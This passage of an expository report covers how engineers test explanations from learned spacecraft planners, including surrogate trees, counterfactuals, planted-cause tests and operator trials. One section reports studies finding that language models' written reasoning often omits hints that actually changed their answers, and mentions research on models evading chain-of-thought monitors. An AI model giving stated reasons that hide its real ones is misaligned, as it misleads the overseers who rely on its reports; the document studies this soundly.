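The tree and the planner can choose the same action for different reasons. Suppose a wheel is failing and both choose to charge. The tree may do so because the battery is at 60 percent, while the planner may be responding to the strange wheel speed. If engineers raise the battery reading and the tree switches to taking a picture but the planner still charges, the tree's explanation was wrong. The tree and the planner agreed in 40 off-nominal cases, so at most 40 of the tree's off-nominal explanations could be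 faithful.

### Counterfactual states

A counterfactual state is an altered input that would have led to a different decision. The software searches for the smallest such change. For the volcano, it might report that the planner would have taken the picture if the battery had been at 71 percent instead of 62.

This claim is stronger than an attribution score because engineers can check it by running the planner on the altered input. The check is exact if the network is deterministic and the flight version is available. At 10 milliseconds per decision, a computer can test 1,000 alternatives in ten seconds.

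However, the altered state may be physically impossible. The planner trained by Stephenson and colleagues receives the satellite's position, the direction to each request and the times when each will be in view. Changing one of these without the others produces a state that can't occur, and the network may respond to it in a way it never would in flight. Engineers can avoid this by changing an earlier event in a simulation, such as skipping a picture on the previous orbit, and letting the simulator calculate the resulting state.

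The answer also depends on how people weigh different quantities, such as 9 percentage points more charge against 4 more minutes before the shadow. The same is true of an optimizer's smallest correction.

An engineer can also simulate what would have happened if the satellite had taken the picture instead of charging. If the simulated battery falls to 8 percent in the shadow, the result shows that charging was sensible, but not that the network charged to avoid that outcome. The network doesn't simulate the future when it makes a choice. It may have responded to some other input that usually accompanied a low battery in training, and relying on that input could lead to a poor decision on another day.

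### A language model's stated reasons

Some planners use a language model to make choices, and engineers can ask the model to explain them. It may write out its reasoning before it answers or give its reasons afterwards. Both kinds of explanation are easy to read and often contain facts that people can check, such as the slope of a hill. It is harder to tell whether the stated reasons affected the choice.

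Researchers test whether an explanation gives the real reasons for a model's answer by adding something to the question that changes the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, but their explanations gave other reasons.

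Reasoning models are language models trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025) tested two of them by planting hints in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning mentioned it only 25 percent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek R1.

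Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate how much a model's written reasoning leaves out, because a model can use a hint without having to write anything down. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) argues that written reasoning is more informative when a task is too hard to do without it. A model that plans a 40-leg route may need its written calculations, so an engineer who reads them may learn how it worked out the distances. But the model could still prefer one valley over another without writing down the reason.

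Newer models have replaced all the models in these tests, and their results could differ. A mission team would need to test the model it intended to use on its own planning tasks. For example, the team could include a note favouring the eastern route in half of the requests. If the model chose that route more often when the note was present but attributed the choice to smoother ground, its stated reasons would be unreliable for that kind of decision.

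A language model can also describe the output of a separate planner. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes this for people who don't know how the planner works. The planner's inputs include maps of the depth of stable ice and the probabilities of different rover speeds for each direction of the Sun. Software can check any claim about these inputs. It can also check a claim about the planner's preferences if the planner optimizes written goals, but not if the preferences exist only in a trained network.

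### Uses in debugging

Engineers developing a planner can use explanations that are often wrong, provided they test them. They have a simulator, can repeat an experiment many times, and face no deadline from an approaching flyby. A saliency map that suggests three possible causes, one of them correct, can save days of searching. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* accepts saliency maps as a way to explore and form hypotheses.

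The policies in the 2025 study could plausibly have a bug because one of their inputs is the fraction of the simulation that has passed. In training, nothing after the end of the simulation counted, so a policy could learn not to charge near the end. If engineers put the policy on a real satellite and let this input rise to 100 percent, the network might stop charging even though the satellite needs power for the next day.

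Suppose engineers see a satellite skip charging late in each planning period. Feature attribution gives a high score to the time input, and a surrogate tree has a branch that stops charging after 90 percent of the period. Neither result proves that the time input is the cause, but both suggest the same experiment. The engineers reset that input to 10 percent and change nothing else. If the policy then charges in nearly every case, they have found the cause and can retrain the policy without that input.

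Post-hoc methods are less useful to a flight engineer who has an hour to decide on a command, because she may not have time to test the explanations they suggest. She is safer relying on the recorded inputs, the shield's actions and a replay.

### Readable policies, checkers and limits

A team can avoid some of these problems by flying the decision tree itself instead of the network it imitates. The branch that the software follows is then the actual cause of the decision. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained tree policies to imitate neural networks and used the trees' simple structure to verify properties such as stability. But the tree may perform worse than the network, and a tree that performs as well may have too many branches for anyone to read.

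Engineers can also keep the learned part small. *Explainable AI-Enhanced Supervisory Control for High-Precision Spacecraft Formation* (Pirayeshshirazinezhad, 2025) describes control software for two spacecraft that fly a kilometre apart and together form an X-ray telescope. A timed automaton, a model made of states and explicit timing rules for moving between them, controls changes between mission phases, so an engineer can explain any change by citing its rule. A neural network suggests settings for the controllers and predicts the resulting energy use and pointing error. Pirayeshshirazinezhad calls this prediction explainability. It would help an operator compare two settings, but it doesn't show how the network arrived at its suggestion.

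In another design, a learned program proposes a plan and conventional software checks it against explicit constraints. The checker can report which constraint a rejected plan violates, as a conventional scheduler would, or list the constraints an accepted plan satisfies. The list explains why the plan is permitted, but not why the learned program proposed it over other permitted plans.

Suppose a satellite has time for one picture, and both a volcano and a harbour pass every check on power, memory and pointing. The network proposes the harbour. The checker reports that the battery will stay above 40 percent and memory use below 80 percent. The report would have been the same for the volcano, so it can't explain why the network proposed the harbour.

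*OrbitTAMP* (2026) describes a planner for spacecraft rendezvous in which one program proposes waypoints and a separate, later stage turns them into a trajectory that respects the constraints. In one experiment with 1,000 test cases, the waypoints came from a trained network, a rule that minimizes movement, or random selection. If a random waypoint and a learned one both lead to permitted trajectories, the constraints can't explain why the network chose its waypoint.

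If people write down an objective as well as the constraints, software can also score the harbour and the volcano and report which is worth more. If the volcano scores higher, the operator knows that the network made a poor choice, but not why. Stephenson and colleagues found that their policies photographed fewer targets than the optimizer did, but with higher average priority, and collected a similar total reward. An explanation taken from the optimizer's schedule could therefore be wrong about the policy even if it describes the optimizer accurately.

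Runtime limits such as the shield work in a similar way but act on each decision as it occurs. The shield in the 2025 study ensures that the battery still holds at least 25 percent when the satellite leaves Earth's shadow. It assumes that the battery charges in sunlight and drains in shadow at the same rate, 100 percent per orbit. If the shadow begins in 0.1 orbits and lasts 0.35, the battery can gain 10 percentage points and then lose 35, so the shield forces the satellite to charge if the battery is below 50 percent now. An operator can check this by hand. However, the shield's rule does not explain why the network chooses to charge when the battery is at 60 percent.

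Researchers can also study the network's internal activity. A simple way is to train a small model, called a probe, to predict something, such as whether the shadow is near, from the activity of one layer. If the probe succeeds, that layer contains the information, but the network may not use it. A stronger test is to change the activity directly and check whether the planner's choice changes.

Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used this kind of intervention in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the 1. But its internal activity showed that one path had estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the model had combined the two. Engineers may eventually be able to compare a planner's stated reasons with its internal activity in this way. For now, tracing even a simple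 calculation takes researchers a lot of work, and their tools capture only part of what a network does. Labels taken from inside a network also need checking, as they do with the peepholes for anomaly detectors.

### What AI Space Cortex explains

Touma, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *AI Space Cortex*, describe an experimental control system for a lander on an icy moon such as Europa, where communication delays and short battery life would leave little time to consult Earth. They tested it on simulated terrain with a robotic arm at JPL. The system decides where to scoop up a sample, and a display called the Explanation Engine shows operators the reasons.

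To choose a site, the system first uses a vision program to divide a camera image into separate objects, sometimes hundreds. Conventional filters remove objects that are the wrong size, too close together, artificial or out of the arm's reach, leaving a few dozen at most. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that accepts images, ranks the remaining candidates and writes a justification. The arm then pushes a penetrometer, a pointed probe, into the best candidates to measure how hard they are.

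The system can give exact reasons why the filters removed an object. If an operator asks why the arm ignored a rock, the answer might be that the rock was out of reach, and anyone can check the distance. The ranking of the remaining sites is harder to explain. In one example, the model recommends a site with a confidence of 8 out of 10 because its "wavy distribution" suggests a soft deposit and its material looks fine-grained, like quartz.

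The penetrometer can confirm that the site is soft enough to scoop, but not that the model ranked it first because of the waves. The operator may also have told the model to be careful and collect something soft, and that instruction could have affected the ranking more than anything in the image. The description of the material may well be correct, since the test area contains quartz sand, but it isn't necessarily the reason the model chose the site. Other justifications mention possible hydrated minerals, which a hardness measurement can't confirm. Touma and colleagues acknowledge that the model infers likely scientific value from its training and doesn't classify minerals by physical principles.

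The Explanation Engine can also ask GPT-4o for a further justification at an operator's request. Because the model writes this justification after the decision, it may fit the chosen site without reflecting how the model ranked it. The display adds a confidence score and marks sites green if the chance of a successful scoop is at least 80 percent, orange from 60 to 79 percent, and red if they are unsuitable. Even perfectly accurate scores would not explain why the model chose a site, but engineers can check how well they predict success by counting successful scoops. If only 12 of 20 sites with a score of 80 percent yield a sample, the scores are probably too high.

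To diagnose arm faults, the system uses a separate program that compares sensor readings with a model of the joints. Engineers can examine its conclusions as they would other model-based diagnoses. The display therefore combines explanations of very different quality, and labels would help operators see which statements come from a measurement, a fixed rule, an explicit model or a language model.

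### The rover drives planned with a generative model

JPL confirms that Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres two days later along routes planned with Anthropic's Claude models. The models analysed orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a path with waypoints. Before sending the commands to Mars, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables.

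Most of this work was verification. The simulation tested whether the commands were compatible with the flight software and, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, predicted the rover's position and any hazards along the way. A route that passes these checks is probably safe to drive. The checks don't show why the model chose one side of a boulder field when the other might have been just as safe, and JPL's account doesn't describe any explanation of the route.

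The model also critiqued its own waypoints and suggested revisions. If the team kept this text, it could be a useful record of which hazards the model mentioned, though it is as uncertain as the model's other stated reasons. The completed drives don't show why the model chose its waypoints either. NASA published a map of the planned and actual routes for the second drive, which helps engineers judge how closely the rover followed the plan. Any difference between the routes may come from the rover's navigation software, which steers around obstacles between waypoints.

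For these drives, verification and human review were arguably enough. People can inspect a route on a map, and the drivers had time to change it before the uplink. There would be much less protection if a similar model planned routes on board and the rover started driving before anyone saw them. Two successful drives are also weak evidence of how often the model would choose a bad route.

Anthropic reports that the drivers adjusted the route through a narrow corridor because images taken from the ground, which the model hadn't received, gave a clearer view of the sand ripples on either side. An engineer investigating why the model had placed the route less precisely could find much of the answer in the list of inputs, without asking the model or examining its network. Engineers can use a record of inputs to establish what information a learned planner lacked, but not how it weighed the information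 it received.

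## Testing whether an explanation is true and whether it helps

When a supplier says its explanations work, it may mean that they match what the software did, or that operators make better decisions after reading them. An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

Suppose an astronaut has one minute to decide whether to switch to a backup pump, and the software shows her all 40 readings behind its recommendation. The explanation is true, but she can't use it in time. Or suppose ground software reports that a picture is missing because the battery was low, when the memory was full. The operators cancel a video to save energy, which also frees memory, and the spacecraft takes the next picture. The false explanation helped them by luck. If they had saved energy by turning down a heater instead, they would have lost the next picture too.

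Teams can test whether explanations are true with thousands of simulated decisions. Testing whether explanations help requires people, usually the busy engineers who run the mission, so it makes sense to test for truth first.

### Planting a known cause

After a real decision, engineers rarely know the true cause, so they have nothing to compare the explanation with. On a ground copy of the planner, they can create the cause themselves:

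1. Run the planner on a simulated day when it takes a certain picture, and save all the inputs. Suppose the camera can start warming up 40 minutes before the last moment for the picture, and needs 20.
2. Change one input that should prevent the picture, such as raising the warm-up time to 50 minutes. Run the planner again, and keep the case only if it now drops the picture.
3. Give the explanation tool the new decision record without revealing the change, and note the cause it reports.
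4. Change the planted cause again and rerun both programs. At 30 minutes the picture should return, and the tool should stop reporting a problem. At 60 the planner should still drop the picture, and the tool should still blame the warm-up.
5. Repeat with other days, other causes and other random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices), and again whenever anyone updates the planner or the tool.

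The engineers know that the warm-up time made the difference because they changed nothing else between the two runs. They can make the test harder by adding a decoy, such as setting the battery to 45 percent when the minimum is 40, which looks low but still allows the picture. A tool that picks the most alarming reading will wrongly give the battery as the reason.

The tool may also report a cause that nobody planted and still be right. The longer warm-up matters only because of when the picture's window closes, so "the window closes too early" is also true. Engineers can check this by extending the window and rerunning the planner. They should also plant two causes at once, such as a cold camera and a full memory. Fixing only one still leaves the picture out of the plan, so a tool that reports only one will lead operators to a repair that fails.

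Here are invented results for a tool tested on ten simulated days per row, with five seeds for each day:

| Planted cause | Correct with planner 4.2 | Correct with planner 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Camera too cold | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Battery too low | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Memory full | 50 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Cold camera and full memory | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 |

Version 4.3 of the planner calculates free memory in a new way, and nobody updated the explanation tool to match. A team that tested the tool only once, before launch, would still trust it after the planner changed.

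If the five errors with version 4.2 all came from one day, the tool can't explain something about that day. If they came from five different days, the answer depends on the seed, and an operator who asked the same question twice could get two explanations. When the seeds hardly affect the result, the fifty runs test only ten cases, far fewer than the 299 in the earlier requirements.

Khan's study of satellite certificates and the experiments that planted hints in language models' questions used similar logic. Khan corrected the model and checked whether each request then fitted. For a neural network, engineers can alter the inputs of the flight version. They can also train a separate network with a known habit, such as skipping pictures whenever a reaction wheel is warm, and see whether the explanation mentions the wheel's temperature. The second test shows what the explanation method can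 detect, but the network that flies may have other kinds of habits. A surrogate's fidelity score can't replace either test, because it only measures whether the surrogate chooses the same actions as the model it imitates.

The method's main weakness is that people can plant only the causes they think of. Having someone other than the tool's developers choose the causes would help, because then nobody could tune the tool to the test.

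### A trial with operators

To find out whether explanations help, a team can ask operators to work through simulated downlinks. One randomly chosen group gets the usual displays plus the explanations, and a comparison group gets only the displays. If the explanations contain data that the displays lack, such as an extra temperature reading, a third group should get that data without the explanations. Otherwise the team can't tell whether operators benefited from the explanations or just from the extra data.

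The trial needs three kinds of case. In a nominal case, the planner decides well and the explanation is true. In a faulty case, the planner makes a bad decision, perhaps because a thermometer has failed, and the explanation accurately reports the temperature the planner used. In a misleading case, the explanation is wrong or leaves out something important. For example, it might attribute a lost picture to the battery when the actual cause was a full memory. Without misleading cases, a trial can't show whether operators would notice a false explanation.

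Test conditions should resemble the mission, because operators who can see all the data immediately may not need an explanation. If the spacecraft is at Neptune, an operator who asks for more data should get it eight hours later on the scenario's clock, after some of her deadlines have passed. The organisers should also delete some telemetry, including samples from around the time of the decision.

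| What to measure | What the operator does | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of the next action | Says what the planner will drop if the battery starts 10 points lower | Compare the answer with a run of the planner |
| Detection of wrong decisions | Says what, if anything, was wrong with a decision | Count the errors found and the false alarms |
| Time to diagnosis | Identifies the cause of a problem | Record the minutes to a correct answer, and count wrong answers separately |
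| Quality of the next command | Writes the goals or commands for the next day | Run them in the simulator, and count goals achieved and limits broken |
| Workload | Fills in a questionnaire after each session | Compare the groups' ratings |
| Calibrated reliance | Accepts or overrides each decision | Report the right and wrong decisions accepted, as separate figures |

Of the ways to measure whether an explanation helps, the quality of the operator's next command is closest to what the mission needs. An operator may diagnose a cold camera in two minutes and then lengthen the wrong activity. A short time to diagnosis can also be misleading by itself, because the operator may have guessed.

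Trust and preference are worth asking about, but they can't replace these measures. Boyer, Robinson and colleagues (2026) examine them alongside performance, workload and situation awareness in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task*. Confidence is a separate measure, and it matters because an operator who is sure of a wrong diagnosis is more dangerous than one who has doubts. *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* describes a study in which people watched videos of robots failing to complete an inspection. The researchers measured what viewers believed about the robot's behaviour, how confident they were in that understanding, and how much they trusted the robot.

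The organisers also have to decide how often the planner will be wrong. *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* describes an experiment in which a simulated system looked for troops in satellite data. The system was right 67 percent of the time in one condition and 84 percent in the other, and the participants weren't told these figures. They could accept each classification or review it by looking at three pieces of satellite data and a statement of the system's confidence. A spacecraft trial could use the same approach, but it would take longer with a realistic error rate. If the planner is right 84 percent of the time, operators have to judge about 63 decisions to see ten wrong ones. If half the decisions are wrong, they only have to judge about 20, but they may become more suspicious than they would be on a real mission.

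### When acceptance rises and judgement gets worse

In an invented trial, operators judge 20 decisions, of which ten are right and ten are wrong.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions accepted | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Wrong decisions accepted | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Total accepted | 14 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Correct judgements | 14 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

A judgement was correct if the operator accepted a right decision or rejected a wrong one. Without explanations, the operators accepted nine right decisions and rejected five wrong ones, for a total of 14 correct judgements. With explanations, they accepted all ten right decisions but rejected only three wrong ones, for a total of 13.

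The explanations made the operators more willing to accept everything, so their reliance became less well calibrated. The supplier could still truthfully report that acceptance rose from 70 to 85 percent, and the operators might well say they trusted the planner more. A difference of one judgement in 20 could easily be chance if it came from a single operator, but a team should take it seriously if it is the average for a large group.

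The result also depends on how often the planner is wrong. Suppose 95 of every 100 decisions are right, and operators accept right and wrong decisions at the same rates as before. Correct judgements then rise from 88 to 96.5. The number of right decisions that operators reject falls from 9.5 to zero, but the number of wrong decisions they accept rises from 2.5 to 3.5.

Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how harmful each mistake is. In this case, the explanations do more harm than good if accepting a wrong decision is over 9.5 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. They are probably worth having when the spacecraft is choosing between similar pictures, but if it is releasing a probe, one extra wrong acceptance could mean losing the mission. A single accuracy figure combines the two kinds of mistake, so a trial should report the acceptance of right and wrong decisions separately.

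### JPL's three-day design simulation

JPL's study for its imagined Neptune mission is the closest to real spacecraft operations. Castano and colleagues used design simulation, in which operators act out their future jobs with early versions of the tools. They wanted to learn how scientists would react to conflicts expressed as probabilities, whether operators would accept a plan whose outcome wasn't fixed, and whether operators would feel confident in reconstructing what had happened on board.

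Six people took part. Two were project team members who already knew the scenario, and they played an investigation scientist and the autonomy engineer. The other four came from JPL flight projects: an instrument scientist, an instrument engineer, a mission planner and a data management engineer. The tools were click-through mock-ups, and a facilitator operated them when a participant asked. This prompted useful conversations about what people wanted to see and why, but it also meant nobody had to find the right screen alone.

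The participants began with telemetry showing an unexpected plume on Triton. Observing the plume again would conflict with the existing plan, and it might have disappeared by the next flyby. They chose goals, examined simulations, and prepared a plan for the spacecraft to image the plume only if its onboard detector found it again. After the uplink, the spacecraft found the plume and imaged it. The researchers then injected a camera reset, so the spacecraft could image only the lower-priority of the features already in the plan. The participants had to use the downlink to work out what had happened.

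The simulations for the plan covered 10,000 outcomes, but participants at first saw only a rough estimate. The detailed results later showed a 2 percent chance of making all three observations the scientists wanted. One scientist complained that the team could have spent a month arguing over which observation to give up, with "a lot of arguments and drama for nothing". Castano and colleagues concluded that some of the detailed simulations should appear earlier.

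Participants used a summary of all the outcomes to find those that came close to a limit, then opened individual plans to see why. For downlink, they compared the telemetry with the predictions that matched the goals the spacecraft had achieved. One engineer pointed out that if the planner's data hadn't arrived yet, moving between these predictions could give "a sense of what the onboard planner chose". That would be a useful provisional answer, though different decisions can produce similar telemetry.

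The autonomy engineer did almost all of the analysis with the timeline, the error messages and the resource graph. Participants used the diagram of task connections less. Castano and colleagues think people may need such a diagram for more complicated plans.

Probabilities also changed the negotiations. When one scientist accepted a new observation, the chance of completing their own fell from almost 100 percent to 70 percent. The scientist felt that this compromised their observation, even though it would probably still happen, and the group discussed ways to relax the plan. Some scientists also found it rather arbitrary to set priorities using models of places people know so little about.

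The participants generally completed their tasks, and Castano and colleagues called the findings preliminary and broadly favourable. In their 2023 summary, however, they wrote that the simulation "largely validated" the tools and showed that operators could "confidently interpret" the autonomy's decisions. The evidence doesn't support this stronger claim. The study had no control group using ordinary displays, and a third of the participants came from the project. Because the researchers had planted the camera reset, they could have scored each diagnosis against a known answer to check whether confident operators were right, but they reported themes and quotations instead.

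The researchers used a design simulation to find problems before anyone wrote the final software. They planned further studies with more tasks, conflicting science goals and several cycles of uplink and downlink.

### Controlled studies of planning explanations

Research on mixed-initiative planning, in which a person and a program solve a problem together, gives one reason to include failures in a trial. Cortellessa and Cesta warned that the shortcomings of automated tools can lead people to use them badly or distrust them. Experiments published in 2005 suggested that people turn to explanations more often when problem solving has failed. Whether people left the solving to the program also depended on their expertise and the difficulty of the task. If a trial includes only easy, successful plans, participants might therefore not read the explanations at all.

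*Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger experiment that measured whether explanations led people to better plans. Crowd workers recruited online were given more goals than any plan could achieve, each worth a fixed number of points. They chose which goals to enforce, looked at the resulting plan, and repeated this for up to 30 minutes. They earned £5 plus a bonus of up to £2.50 that grew with their best score.

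Half of the participants could ask why a plan didn't achieve a certain goal, and the software listed the goals they would have to give up to achieve it. The software had calculated every minimal conflict among the goals in advance and took its answers from these conflicts, so the explanations were true of the model.

The researchers tested three problems, each with 50 people who had the explanations and 50 who didn't. About half of the participants did all three.

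| Problem | Goals and preferences | Minimal conflicts | Effect of explanations on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering packages with two trucks | 15 | 37 | Significantly higher from 15 minutes onwards |
| Organising a family's afternoon | 13 | 25 | Significantly higher throughout |
| Collecting and sending data with a Mars rover | 14 | 102 | Slightly higher, but not significantly |

The rover problem is the most relevant to spacecraft and had the weakest result. People with explanations made faster progress at first, but people without them caught up. After 30 minutes, the p-value for the difference in average scores was 0.88, so a difference at least that large would be very likely even if the explanations had no effect. The advantage was clearer among people who had used the tool before, though rarely statistically significant. Eifler and colleagues suggest that the rover problem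 takes more experience because it combines limited resources with time windows.

Participants rated the explanations' helpfulness at about 6 out of 7 on all three problems, so a team that relied on such ratings would not have known that the scores hardly differed on one of them.

The comparison may also be biased, because the researchers removed people from the explanation group if they never asked a question but didn't filter the other group in an equivalent way. People who ask questions may be more careful planners, which could explain some of the explanation group's advantage. The study supports the idea that true explanations of conflicts can help people choose between goals. It doesn't test reliance, because the participants were looking for good plans and the software never gave them a false reason.

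When the researchers asked the group without explanations what they would have liked to know, 16 percent of the answers described conflicts between goals. Another 14 percent concerned the rules of the model, such as whether a truck could return by the same road. Scientists new to a mission may have many questions about the rules, which a list of conflicts doesn't answer.

### The Daphne-AT assistant

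Daphne-AT is an experimental assistant that helps astronauts detect, diagnose and repair faults in a spacecraft's life support. *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT* (Josan, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) reports a test with 12 people who had backgrounds in science or engineering. Each person had one session with the assistant and one without it, and in each session tried to resolve five simulated problems, such as a failure of the equipment that removes carbon dioxide.

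Participants resolved an average of 4.1 problems with Daphne-AT, compared with 2.7 without it, and their workload rating fell from 65.97 to 45.53. Both differences were statistically significant. Situation awareness rose slightly, but the increase was just short of significance. Because the assistant also detected faults and suggested causes and procedures, the experiment does not show how much its explanations contributed to these results.

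Texas A&M Engineering reports that Daphne-AT made no significant difference to how long people took to resolve problems in a further, more realistic trial. The trial took place in NASA's Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA), a mock habitat in Houston where eight crews of four each spent 45 days. Daniel Selva, who leads the research, attributes part of the change from the laboratory results to the participants' training and experience. They were engineers, pilots and other professionals, and had more time to practise than the graduate students in the laboratory.

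Trust ratings did not clearly differ between the laboratory and HERA. Josan (2024) reports in *Evaluation of Trust in a Virtual Assistant Utilized for Enhancing Crew Autonomy* that the 12 laboratory participants averaged 30.67. The 16 people in HERA averaged 25.95 when they worked alone and 30.60 when they worked in groups of four. The gap between individuals in the two settings is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 4.1, so it could easily be due to chance.

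Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) later tested the explanations themselves in *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*. They divided 30 people into three groups and gave each group an assistant with a different level of accuracy (high, medium or low). Everyone diagnosed problems in one session with explanations and one without. With explanations, people performed better, understood the situation better, and reported more confidence and trust.

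The assistant's accuracy affected performance, workload and confidence, but had no significant effect on trust. If people's trust had been well calibrated, those with the least accurate assistant should have trusted it less. The groups were small, so the experiment may have missed a real difference in trust. Even so, the result is a reason not to use trust as evidence that an explanation works. An average gain in performance, like a single accuracy figure, can also hide losses on the cases where the assistant is wrong.

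Detailed explanations may help most when the diagnosis is uncertain. *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026) compared basic explanations, which described the likelihood of each diagnosis in words, with advanced ones that gave numbers and detailed reasons. Participants did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, but the advanced explanations were particularly effective in those cases. This fits the earlier example of the stuck heater, where an engineer needed the load readings to choose between several causes.

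### Whether explanations build warranted trust

Castano and colleagues present the ability to explain decisions as a practical way to get users to trust autonomy. Trust is warranted only if it matches how good the decisions are, and evidence from other fields suggests that explanations often raise trust without bringing it closer to that match.

*Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested explanations with 85 doctors and medical students, who each examined 80 chest X-rays with the help of an AI system. They saw written explanations, highlighted areas of the image, both together, or no explanation. Written explanations led people to rely on the system too much, while text and highlighting together were the most useful. When the system's answer was right but the explanation contained a lot of incorrect information, the explanation did harm.

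The finding is a concern for any mission that plans to use a language model to write explanations, although doctors reading X-rays differ from engineers reading telemetry. Fluent text may persuade operators even when it is false. Linking each sentence to a graph might help, as the highlighting did, but this would need testing with operators.

Other studies give mixed results. The review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* covers 20 papers on explanations. Several reported more trust and reliance, while others reported more mental effort, slower work or no gain in trust. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compared several kinds of explanation in an experiment with 286 people and found that counterfactuals helped and confidence scores had shortcomings.

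How much explanations help also depends on the operator's experience. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* reports that heat maps reduced controllers' mental workload, and that less experienced controllers reported a greater effect and were more willing to adopt the system. Some experienced controllers preferred the version without explanations. A spacecraft trial that used only students could therefore overestimate the benefit to veteran flight engineers, as the two Daphne-AT trials also suggest.

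People may accept bad advice because checking it takes too much effort. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes research suggesting that people rely less on wrong answers when engaging with an explanation takes less effort or brings more benefit. A busy operator has little reason to check an explanation if doing so takes as long as solving the original problem.

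Designers can use this. In the stuck heater example, a tired engineer might accept a paragraph about why the software suspected the camera. If the display instead showed the drop in load next to a healthy camera's power use, she could see at a glance that the two matched and the diagnosis was probably wrong.
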